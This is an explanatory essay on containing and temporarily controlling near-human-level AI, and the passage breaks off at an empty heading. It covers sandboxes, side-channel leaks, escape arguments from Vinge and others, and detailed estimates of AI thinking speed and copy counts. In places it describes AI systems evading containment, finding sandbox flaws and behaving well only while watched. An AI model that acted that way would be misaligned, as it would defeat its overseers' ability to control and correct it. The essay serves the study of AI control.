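# Containing AI systems near human level: speed, numbers and the limits of temporary control

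## What are containment and temporary control of a near-human-level AI?

AI containment means placing technical and physical limits on what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever its goals. Most writing on the subject is about machines far more intelligent than any person, and it is easy to see why those would be difficult to contain. Less attention has been given to whether a system only about as able as a skilled professional would be especially difficult to contain and get useful work from.

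On the face of it, containing an AI near human level should not be especially difficult, because people already confine and restrict others who are as clever as they are. Prisons hold inmates as clever as the guards, and some who are cleverer. Banks let clerks handle money the clerks would like to have, and hospitals lock drug cabinets against their own nurses. None of these arrangements requires the people in charge to be cleverer than the people they restrict. They depend on walls, shared duties and records that somebody reads the next morning. They also depend on inmates thinking at human speed, so that a night spent planning an escape gives an inmate only one night's worth of planning.

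A prison inmate thinks at roughly the same speed as the guards, but a computer program of the same ability might do a week's thinking during a guard's coffee break. An operator who wants more of it can also start another thousand copies from the same file. The questions are whether speed and numbers alone make such a system hard to confine and direct, and what people could gain by controlling it for a limited time.

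### Models, agents and sandboxes

Suppose a company trains its own AI and uses it as a research assistant. The training produces a model, which *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines, for its own purposes, as a computer program, often created by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. On its own, a model only responds to inputs. It becomes an agent once engineers connect it to software tools and let it take many steps toward a goal. The company's assistant is an agent that reads papers, writes code, starts experiments on the company's computers, looks at the results and chooses what to try next.

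A copy is one running instance of a model. Since the trained model is a file, the company can run one copy one day and four hundred the next, each with its own assignment and all with the same strengths and flaws. The copies work inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep programs from affecting anything outside it. If a copy deletes every file in its sandbox, it ruins the experiment there without affecting the company's other systems, such as payroll.

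Containment includes the sandbox, the lack of an internet connection and the cap on how much computing the assistant may use. If these limits work, they work even against an assistant that is trying to get around them. The company also wants steering, which means that the assistant does the work the researchers intend and changes course when they tell it to. If a researcher calls off a line of experiments at noon and the assistant is still running them at three, steering has failed, even though nothing has left the sandbox.

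Alignment concerns the goals and values behind an AI's behavior. Song and colleagues define it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behavior, goals and values, and they note that current emphasis tends to fall on behavior. But an assistant might follow every instruction, as long as somebody reads its logs, to serve aims that nobody at the company intended. That assistant is misaligned even though the company can steer it, at least for now. Conversely, an assistant with good aims and no sandbox can still wipe a shared database through a misunderstanding.

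Older writings speak of "boxing" or "confinement", and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats both words as synonyms of containment. "Confinement" had a narrower meaning in computer security, where the term began. IAI's *The AI containment problem* traces it to the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who in 1973 posed the problem of confining an ordinary program while it runs. Lampson was concerned with leaks of information, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defines containment for intelligent machines in similar terms. The machine must compute its answers without leaking classified information, and no answer it gives, to any input it accepts, may encode or entail such information.

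The condition on how the machine computes deals with side channels. IAI gives the example of a program that governs a cooling fan and could in principle use the fan to send Morse code. The condition on answers deals with the ordinary output that people ask for and read. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out an awkward consequence of this condition in 2010. If a machine is sealed completely in a simulated world, every fact about the real world becomes classified, and the machine cannot help with any real problem. A research assistant, for example, would be fully contained but useless, because it could never see the company's data or report a finding.

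Containment comes in degrees, and every useful degree leaves at least one channel open, because somebody has to read the assistant's report and act on it. Unlike a prison, which can stop an inmate's letters without losing anything it wanted from the inmate, the company would lose the assistant's useful work if it blocked the reports.

### What "near human level" means

A near-human-level AI system is roughly as able as a skilled person at most mental work, though better at some tasks and worse at others. This is close to Song and colleagues' definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI "that can do most cognitive work as well as humans." It is well short of what they call artificial superintelligence, which can do any cognitive work far better than people.

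The qualification about being better at some tasks and worse at others matters because machines have never matched people evenly. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers of the time played chess well if somebody typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move the actual pieces would have been complicated and unreliable. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become efficient at it. The kind of rational thinking that chess needs is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, so people find it hard and therefore overrate it.

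At the end of 2026, the abilities of AI systems are still uneven. The strongest models write most of the code at the companies that build them and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are much less reliable at controlling robots or carrying an open-ended research question through to a sound result.

"Human level" is therefore a kind of average, and a poor guide to how hard a system is to contain. That depends on the particular skills that would help the system get out or get something past the person who checks its work, such as finding flaws in software or persuading a tired engineer. A research assistant could be a mediocre scientist but excellent at breaking into computer systems, which would make it hard to contain and not very useful. The company would much prefer the opposite, but it cannot choose freely. People who write software well can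 usually also see the weaknesses in other people's software, and there is no obvious reason for an AI system to be different. The assistant that a research company most wants is therefore likely to be good at finding flaws in its own sandbox.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways an intellect could surpass the human one. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on the book, summarizes them. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and adding more of them or organizing them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot. It need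 not be faster than people or better at the things they already do.

In the near-human-level case, an AI may exceed people in speed and numbers but not in quality of thought. The company's assistant may run many times faster than its human colleagues, and may have four hundred copies, but no copy has a thought that a good researcher could not have had.

Speed and numbers are not interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching together finish only a bit sooner than one. Extra minds help when the work splits into parallel parts, but communication between them adds overhead. Large groups are also slow to react with their full intelligence. A shop employee can step in front of a thief within seconds, but the retail chain may have taken months or years to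 work out what employees should do about thieves.

The post concludes that a fast system can do anything a comparable collective can do, at least as well. It considers one possible exception, the variety of knowledge and approaches in a group, but sets it aside because a single fast system could vary its approach over time. That seems right for problem-solving, but containing a collective poses a different difficulty. One very fast copy may act before the person watching it has finished reading its output, while four hundred copies at ordinary speed give that person time to read the output of only a few.

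Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but each could eventually lead to the others, since fast or numerous minds can work on building better ones. A company whose AI assistants do AI research therefore cannot count on them never producing a qualitatively smarter system.

### Control for a limited time

Temporary control is one response to that prospect. It means keeping a possibly untrustworthy system contained and useful for a limited period, using its work, and then relying on something more lasting. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for writing about nanotechnology, called such measures "transitional" in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015). He assumed that AI is on the threshold of rapidly improving itself, that nobody can see how it works inside, that commercial pressure guarantees people will use it anyway, and that no adequate solution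 is ready. Transitional measures could then give researchers more time to study the problem and let them experiment with the systems. They might also let people use the systems' own abilities to work out how to manage such systems. Drexler was thinking of superintelligence, but the plan also applies to weaker systems, where it ought to be easier. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, similarly claimed only that a confinement protocol might delay the harm while people benefit from the machine.

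In the company, this would mean running the assistants under tight restrictions for a couple of years, checking what they produce, and assigning some of them to develop better tests of whether an AI system deserves trust. When the tests are good enough, the company relies on them and relaxes the restrictions. This is much easier than containing the assistants permanently, because the restrictions only have to hold until the tests are ready. If the better tests never arrive, the company has to rely on the restrictions for far longer than the two years it designed them for.

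### From the docile machine to the capable agent

The worry is about as old as the field. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species should feel greatly humbled. The mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing, instead held in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, which people would now call alignment.

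Good's better-known statement dates from 1965. Good wrote that once people had built one ultraintelligent machine, they would never have to invent anything again, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." An article in Gizmodo points out that people who quote the sentence often leave out this condition. The condition is odd because people would learn from the machine how to control it, so it would have to cooperate before anyone knew how to make it cooperate. Temporary control adopts the same plan, but uses a less capable machine and contains it while it explains how to keep it under control.

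According to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed surrounding advanced machines with rules or physical confinement so that people could examine and use the results safely. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, rejected the proposal. He called confinement "intrinsically impractical" because a captive that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with advice that set it free. This early argument against containment assumed only human-level ability running at much higher speed, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He distinguished it from "strong superhumanity", which would be more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind.

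For a long time afterward, the discussion stayed mostly among philosophers and theorists, and mostly concerned superintelligence. As late as 2025, *Guillotine* (2025), which proposes a design for isolating malicious AI systems, reported no known earlier paper that worked out confinement in detail at the level of actual computer systems. By then companies were giving agents software tools and long assignments, and containment had become a practical question. In 2026 OpenAI agents got onto the internet during a series of cyberattacks, including one on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That September Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed an order on AI safety that may lead to the development of a kill switch.

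Vinge was guessing when he wrote "say" before his factor of a million, but people can measure the speed of the agents of 2026 and count their copies.

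## How fast do AI systems think, and how many copies can a data center run?

A captive machine that thought a million times faster than a human, the factor Vinge used, would get nearly two years of thought in every minute. No AI system of 2026 is nearly that fast. Companies serve their large models at roughly two to twenty times the speed at which people think in words, and this advantage often shrinks when the system has to complete a real task.

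The speed multiplier is how many times faster than a person an AI system does the thinking part of a task. Multiplying clock time by it gives subjective time, which is how long a person would need to do the same thinking. At a multiplier of ten, an agent gets an hour of subjective time during a six-minute coffee break. An operator can choose a higher multiplier or more copies, but on a given set of chips, increasing one reduces the other because of how language models generate text.

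### One token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word averages about one and a third tokens. The model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. A model can process a long prompt quickly because all the tokens are there from the start and the chips can work on them together. It has to generate its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

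For each token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter in use. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training.) Modern chips do this arithmetic much faster than they fetch the parameters from memory, so the fetching limits the speed of a single copy.

A model with 100 billion parameters is a realistic example. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, uses between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters for each token. At half a byte per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model fills 50 gigabytes. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, Nvidia's B200 chip reads 8,000 gigabytes a second from memory and can do 9,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. The chip can therefore read the whole model 160 times a second. Because it has to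 read the whole model to produce each token, one copy can generate at most 160 tokens a second. The arithmetic for those tokens takes less than four thousandths of a second, so the chip's arithmetic units spend the rest of the second idle while it reads from memory.

Nvidia's H200 chip has more and faster memory than the older H100 but the same arithmetic capacity. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, a blog post by the investment firm Wing, reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much text as the H100 with one widely used model. Its memory is only 43 percent faster, so some of the gain presumably came from the larger memory, which lets a chip run more copies at once.

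A chip can use its idle arithmetic capacity by serving many copies together. Once it has fetched a parameter, it can apply it to the next token of fifty copies as easily as to one. But each copy also needs its own store of intermediate results about its text, which the other copies can't use. SemiAnalysis points out that an agent's session mostly adds to text the model has already processed, so keeping this store avoids much recalculation. The chip still has to read a copy's store for each new token that copy produces.

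If each copy's private store takes 2 gigabytes, the chip reads 52 gigabytes per token when it runs one copy and produces about 154 tokens a second. When it runs fifty copies, it reads 150 gigabytes for each round of fifty tokens and produces almost 2,700 tokens a second, or about 53 per copy. Total output is seventeen times higher, but each copy runs about a third as fast.

Real systems behave the same way, though the details are messier. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) replayed recorded sessions of coding agents and added simultaneous agents until the system missed a speed target. Adding agents raised total output but slowed each agent. The sessions ran for up to 200 turns and accumulated more than 100,000 tokens, so the private stores were large.

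Engineers can make a single copy run faster than one chip allows. They can split the model across many chips, each of which reads only its own slice, or have a small model predict several tokens ahead so that the large model can check them all in one pass. The first method requires the chips to exchange results for every token, and the second wastes arithmetic on wrong predictions. An operator can nearly always make one copy faster by using hardware that could otherwise have run several slower ones.

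### Serving speeds and human speeds

Artificial Analysis set targets of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model that anyone can download, based on its measurements of services that customers can buy. Its targets for OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b run from 100 to 2,000 tokens a second.

People read silently at around 240 words a minute and talk at around 150. Epoch AI uses a figure of 380 words a minute for human thinking, which is a little over eight tokens a second.

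| Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of speech | Multiple of reading | Multiple of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 900 | 6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 2,700 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| 180 | 8,200 | 55 | 34 | 22 |
| 2,000 | 91,000 | 610 | 380 | 240 |

Nobody can read along with an agent even at the slowest of these speeds. It is less clear whether the agent thinks faster than its reader, because the amount of thought in a token varies. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person about an hour. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through only about 30,000 tokens in that hour. At 60 tokens a second, about seven times the person's rate, GPT-5 would need 28 minutes for a task that uses 100,000 tokens and more than four and a half hours for one that uses a million.

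Other tasks show the opposite pattern. GPT-5, for example, translates with far fewer tokens than Epoch AI's thinking rate would predict for a human translator. The figure of 380 words a minute also covers only the thinking that people do in words, so it leaves out useful wordless thinking, such as a mechanic immediately recognizing a failed bearing by its sound.

The better measure is how long a system takes to finish a task compared with a skilled person. That ratio varies by task, so any single number for "AI speed" is an average over an unstated mix of tasks.

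The most quoted forecast is from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes a possible AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. That is well beyond near human level, but the estimates of speed and numbers don't depend on the system being that capable. Amodei expects that the computers used to train such a system could run millions of instances of it, and that each could absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Measured by writing speed, AI systems already on sale reach the low end of that range, but no large model on sale reaches the high end. Amodei adds that the physical world, or other software the system has to use, may respond too slowly for it to work at full speed.

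### From thinking speed to working speed

Outside delays reduce an AI system's speed advantage. Suppose one of the research company's staff takes ten hours to do a job, spending eight hours thinking and two waiting for a test program to run. The AI assistant, with a speed multiplier of 50, does the thinking in just under ten minutes, but the test program still takes two hours. The assistant finishes the job in 2.16 hours, about 4.6 times as fast as the researcher.

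In general, let *f* be the share of a person's time on the task that goes into thinking, and let *s* be the speed multiplier. If the person needs a time *T*, the system needs *fT/s* for the thinking and (1 − *f*)*T* for everything else. Dividing *T* by the sum gives the effective speed-up:

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

With *f* = 0.8 and *s* = 50, this is 1 / (0.2 + 0.016), or about 4.6. The result never exceeds 1 / (1 − *f*), which is 5 here, however large *s* becomes.

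| Share spent thinking | *s* = 10 | *s* = 50 | *s* = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 50 | 100 |

Across Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human thinking speed, the overall speedup goes from 3.6 to 4.8 times for the job that is 80 percent thinking, and from 9 to 50 times for a job that is 99 percent thinking.

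The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, which computer scientists have used since 1967 to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) applies the same reasoning to fast machines in general. Some problems can be split among many processors. One processor needs about *N* steps to add up *N* numbers, while *N* processors can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in about log *N* steps. Other problems contain a chain of steps that each need the result of the one before, and no number of processors can shorten the chain. The paper also notes that the world responds slowly from a fast controller's point of view, because the faster the controller runs, the more of its own cycles a command and its response take up. In the example above, the two hours of waiting come to a hundred hours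 of subjective time.

The share of working time that an AI agent spends thinking depends heavily on the job. An agent searching a program's source code for flaws waits only for its own chips, so its share is close to 100 percent. An agent that grows bacteria spends most of its time waiting for them to grow. Work in ordinary office software falls in between, and 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support* (2026) estimates that agents operate desktop programs no faster than people do. The serving system also adds delays. For DeepSeek's model, Artificial Analysis allows up to ten seconds before an answer begins at its slowest speed target and up to three seconds at its fastest. Over 200 turns, that could add about half an hour at the slowest target or ten minutes at the fastest.

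OpenAI's agents take on harder tasks than they used to and succeed more often, but the company similarly does not expect its research as a whole to speed up as much, because the process has many other bottlenecks.

The formula is only a first approximation, because it treats waiting time as fixed and unusable. An agent can work on another job while a test runs, or start ten tests at once. It may also find a way to calculate a result that a person would have got by experiment. These shortcuts raise the effective speed-up, and an agent with a hundred subjective hours to fill may well look for them. But unavoidable delays give the people in charge a chance to notice what the agent is doing.

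### Counting copies from the training run

Estimates of the number of copies often start from the observation that training a model takes vastly more computing than running it. Whoever has just trained the first near-human-level system therefore has enough chips to run a great many copies of it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put numbers on this in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Karnofsky took most of the framework from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needs of advanced AI partly from comparisons with the brain. The assumption was that a system able to do anything a remote worker can do would arrive around 2036. It would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The rest is division:

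10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds

10^16 seconds ÷ 31.5 million seconds per year ≈ 317 million years

The computing power used to train the system could thus run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky compared this to more than a thousand times Google's workforce, or 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He thought that this many copies could be dangerous with only ordinary professional skills, and no superhuman insight, if they worked together against people.

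Counting in tokens gives a much smaller number. Training a model with *P* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 2*P* operations per token to make predictions and roughly another 4*P* to work out how each parameter should change, or about 6*PD* operations in total. Running the finished model takes about 2*P* operations per token, so the computing used for training could generate about 3*D* tokens of output, regardless of the model's size.

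If the training data came to 20 trillion tokens, the developer has enough compute to generate 60 trillion tokens of output. A person thinking at Epoch AI's rate of 380 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 240,000 tokens a day, or 72 million in a year of 300 working days. So 60 trillion tokens equal about 830,000 worker-years. Karnofsky's figure is about 380 times higher.

Nearly all the disagreement is about how much training a model needs for its size. If Karnofsky's system thinks at a person's speed of about eight tokens a second, then 10^14 operations a second correspond to a model with about 6 trillion parameters. Using 10^30 operations to train such a model would take about 28,000 trillion tokens, 1,400 times the 20 trillion in the token count. Part of this difference disappears because Karnofsky's copies work around the clock, fitting about 3.65 human working years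 into each year. Dividing 1,400 by 3.65 gives the factor of 380.

Karnofsky's assumption about the computing needed to run each copy was, if anything, too high. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 at eight tokens a second would need between a hundredth and a twentieth as much. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, a two-thousandth of what Karnofsky assumed for training. Using that run in the calculation reduces the result to about 160,000 copies for a year. But the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, training runs will reach 10^30 operations around 2030, well before Karnofsky's date.

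The largest uncertainty in the token count is how many tokens a year's work takes. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for an hour's task. At that rate, a working year would take 240 million to 2.4 billion tokens, and the 830,000 worker-years would shrink to between 25,000 and 250,000. Chips also use less of their arithmetic capacity when serving a model than when training one, because they spend so much of the time waiting for memory. Epoch AI assumes that they use 5 to 30 percent in serving. If a company got 40 percent in training and 10 percent in serving, the population would be a quarter as large. On the other hand, the 6*PD* formula leaves out the long practice on tasks that developers now add after the first round of training. If that practice took as much computing as the first round, the total computing used for training could run twice as many workers.

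A worker-year also measures an amount of work rather than a number of copies. If the training run lasted three months, the same chips, at equal efficiency, could produce the 830,000 worker-years in three months, matching about 3.3 million people who keep office hours. That makes Amodei's "millions" look reasonable, but it counts workers at human speed. If each copy ran day and night at 50 times human speed, about 18,000 copies would use the entire capacity, and in practice fewer, since fast serving lowers total output. A single data center could plausibly run millions of copies, or run copies at 100 times human speed, but doing both at once would take far more hardware than the training run used.

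*Counting AGIs*, a post from 2024, quotes an earlier estimate that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run something like 300,000 copies of it, if each copy writes ten words a second.

### Counting copies from the chips

Another way to estimate the number of copies is to ignore training and count the chips available for running models. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for this purpose, and that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. Those chips were equivalent to 80 million workers if a worker thinks 240,000 tokens a day, between 2.4 million and 24 million if a worker is defined by the tokens GPT-5 needs for eight hours of software tasks, and about 100,000 if a worker is defined by the computation of a human brain, assumed to be 10^15 operations a second. Epoch AI combined the two token-based methods into a central estimate of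 7 million workers, with a range of 400,000 to about 300 million.

Most of that range comes from uncertainty about what a digital worker is. Tokens are easier to count and give a rough answer for one data center. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. It could produce about 28 trillion tokens a day if its output per chip matched that of OpenAI's fleet. A copy that writes 60 tokens a second without stopping produces 5.2 million a day, so the site could run around five million such copies. At 180 tokens a second, it could run well under two million. Long sessions would lower both numbers because they take up more memory. Pauses would raise them because a copy waiting for a test to finish needs hardly any chip time.

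A post on 01.me estimated that there were only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. One of its methods divides the large providers' revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the cost of a worker at current token prices. Each worker is assumed to use 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 tokens a second for 160 working hours. That is twelve times as many tokens per day as Epoch AI's thinker uses, so the worldwide figure doesn't really conflict with a similar one for OpenAI alone.

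More recent work starts from memory, which limits both speed and numbers. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many top-end chips manufacturers could build and how many agents those chips could serve. The estimate is tens to hundreds of millions of agents running the most capable models of the day. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range as 33 million to 171 million at the same time. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports an upper bound of nearly 2 billion with cheap models. These totals are for all the world's new chips, and delays in building data centers could delay the use of some of them.

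Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. In one recent year, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while the capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026). The difference is consistent with chips having to wait for memory, because better memory or better links between chips can let them serve many more agents even if they do no more arithmetic.

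An operator can choose how to divide such capacity between speed and number of copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its computing power. The copies are superintelligent, which again doesn't affect the arithmetic. The forecast equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies that people think at ten words a second. By Epoch AI's slower rate for human thought, the same copies would run at almost 80 times human speed.

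These figures count agents, which are not yet equivalent to employees. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the strongest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of staff. If one copy of a system cannot do a job, a million copies working separately cannot do it either, though large groups of agents have produced some results that nobody expected from a single agent.

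### When each answer takes heavy computation

The number of copies a data center can run depends on how much computing power each one needs. Companies can improve a model's answers by letting it write out much more reasoning first, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. In February 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if developers increasingly improve models this way when customers use them, the first human-level models will have less impact than people expected.

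If near-human work takes a hundred times as many tokens as the count above allowed, the 830,000 worker-years fall to 8,300. That is comparable to the staff of a large company, which people have long experience of supervising. Each copy would also work more slowly if the extra tokens had to be generated one after another, as in a long chain of reasoning. Running separate attempts in parallel uses more chips but takes hardly any more time.

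Much depends on when the computation is used. A developer can also use it during training, for example by letting a model work out answers at great length and then training a new version to reach them quickly. The finished system may then still be cheap to run, and Ord considered the effects of this route more ambiguous. The October 2025 revision, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, kept the main argument but softened some of its claims (Ord, 2025).

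Critics have answered in two ways. The first is that people mistake the higher cost of longer tasks for a higher cost of thinking. An agent that works on a week-long project will use more tokens than one that fixes a small bug, just as a person would use more hours. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring an AI's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. If that fraction stays the same, longer tasks do not reduce the number of workers that a given set of chips can replace. By this measure, the early evidence does not favor Ord. An hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, and Epoch AI put the cost of the same work by GPT-5 at $1 to $10, even though the model uses a very large number of tokens.

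The other answer is that the burden does not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of Ord's analysis but points out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls rapidly. According to Epoch AI's overview of its economic research, Luke Emberson and David Roodman have since found that this cost has fallen about 47 percent a quarter, or thirteenfold a year, since 2023 on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a hundredfold burden disappears in less than two years. The rate varies a good deal between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found a yearly fall of more than twentyfold on one set of mathematics problems and only about threefold on a harder one.

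Falling prices do not fully answer the objection, because they apply to a fixed level of ability. The first near-human-level system will be a new frontier model, and *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the best models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* described demand for tokens as growing faster than supply, which may also push up the price of the best models even as older levels of ability get cheaper.

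Ord is therefore probably right about the first months, but the argument probably doesn't extend to the first several years. The initial population could be hundreds of times smaller than the headline estimates, but it would not stay that small for long. If costs keep falling thirteenfold a year, a company that can just afford to run four hundred copies of its research assistant could run about five thousand equally able copies a year later for the same money.

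## Can speed and numbers add up to a different kind of ability?

Each of five thousand copies of a good researcher is still only a good researcher. But a company that designs its containment for a skilled professional needs to know whether enough copies together, or one copy running fast enough, could do things that no skilled professional can. If they could, "near human level" would be a misleading description of the whole system, even though it fit each copy.

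### Would a fast dog become clever?

Vinge thought speed had limits. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not. For Vinge, this was the difference between weak and strong superhumanity. He also thought that after a few thousand years, a human mind that never grew would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". A mind running at a million times human speed would live through three thousand years in a little over a day.

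In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked an internet mailing list whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough, and whether a dog's would. The case for the human brain starts from the universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Bostrom pointed out that a person of normal intelligence could also run any program, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. So in principle, the person could work through by hand a program much cleverer than they are.

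A person could in principle simulate a genius's brain by hand on scrap paper, but this is not much use. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, the figure Epoch AI uses, a person doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to simulate one second of the genius's thinking. A person running 50 times faster would still need about 630,000 years. Somebody else would also have to supply the program, and the person doing the calculations would not understand the answer.

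The replies on the list were divided. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, thought the answer was no if intelligence means something like smartness and yes if it means raw computing power. Hara Ra (1997), in a reply with the same title, quoted another member, Hal Finney, who had argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long or hard they thought.

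The dog is a poor model for an AI agent. Even a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce no lasting body of knowledge, because a dog cannot record what it notices, test which of two guesses is right, or build an instrument that detects what its nose misses. People can do all three, and over a few thousand years they went from tally marks to particle accelerators with much the same brains. Vinge made a similar point about tools when he guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good 1993 computer could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. The agents of 2026 keep notes, write and run programs, and read what other agents and people have written, so in this respect they are like people rather than dogs.

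Finney's objection is harder to answer. An agent's notes change what it knows, but they don't make it a better thinker. Some ideas may need a kind of thought that a competent mind never has, even with a library and a thousand years to use it. Nobody has tested this on a person, and we can't settle the question from human history because history includes geniuses as well as competent people.

Bostrom later avoided part of the problem by distinguishing a system's direct reach from its indirect reach. In *Superintelligence 5*, direct reach covers the tasks a system can do itself, and indirect reach also covers the tasks it could get done by first creating something better suited to them. For example, people cannot fly, but they can build aircraft. Similarly, a group of AI researchers might never have a thought beyond the ability of a good human researcher and still train a model that does.

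But indirect reach has no time limit. For a plan to control the company's assistants for two years, it matters a great deal if they could build a smarter system in six months, and hardly at all if they would need thirty years. How long they would need depends on how well they can turn speed and numbers into research progress.

### Splitting the work

Suppose a research job would take one person 1,000 hours. Of these, 950 hours are separate pieces that different people could do at the same time, and 50 hours are a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. A thousand copies working at human speed finish the separate pieces in 57 minutes. The chain then takes another 50 hours, during which 999 of the copies are idle. The whole job takes just under 51 hours, which is about 20 times faster than one person.

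This is Amdahl's law again, with the share of the job that can be split, *p*, in place of the share spent thinking, and the number of copies, *N*, in place of the speed multiplier:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

With *p* = 0.95 and *N* = 1,000, this comes to 19.6, and a million copies would raise it only to 20. A single copy thinking a thousand times faster than a person would finish the job in an hour if it never had to wait for anything outside itself, because extra speed, unlike extra copies, also shortens the steps that must be done in order.

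Amdahl's law describes a job of fixed size. A company with a thousand research assistants would more likely give them a thousand times as much work, and would want to know how much more research it got. A common model makes research output proportional to *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many produce only ten times as much, because they duplicate one another's work, spend time reading one another's results, and have to move on to less promising ideas once somebody has taken the best ones.

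Running copies faster avoids these losses. If every copy runs *s* times faster, the same group does the same work in 1/*s* of the time, so output is proportional to *s* × *N*^λ. But running fewer copies to make each one faster can reduce total output. The Nvidia chip in the earlier example could run one copy at 154 tokens a second or fifty copies at 53 each. Switching from fifty copies to one would make the remaining copy 2.9 times faster, but at λ = 0.5 losing the other 49 would divide output by about 7, so the company would lose more than half its research output.

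Nobody knows the right value of λ. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and guessed that the number of scientists grew by about the same factor. Taken at face value, these figures put λ near zero. The commenter attributed the decline to how science is organized, since scientists can read only so many papers and most results go unnoticed.

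A physicist in the same discussion instead blamed the growing difficulty of the problems. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, needed little more than a sample, a surface to put it on and a few wires, and they won a Nobel Prize. Some years later, a publishable result required stacking several perfectly clean sheets without letting the wrong ones touch. The physicist also doubted that shrinking science to its size in the 1700s would leave progress unchanged. That doubt seems right, and it makes a λ near zero implausible. On this account, the extra scientists helped, but the work got harder around the same time.

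### The slow corporation

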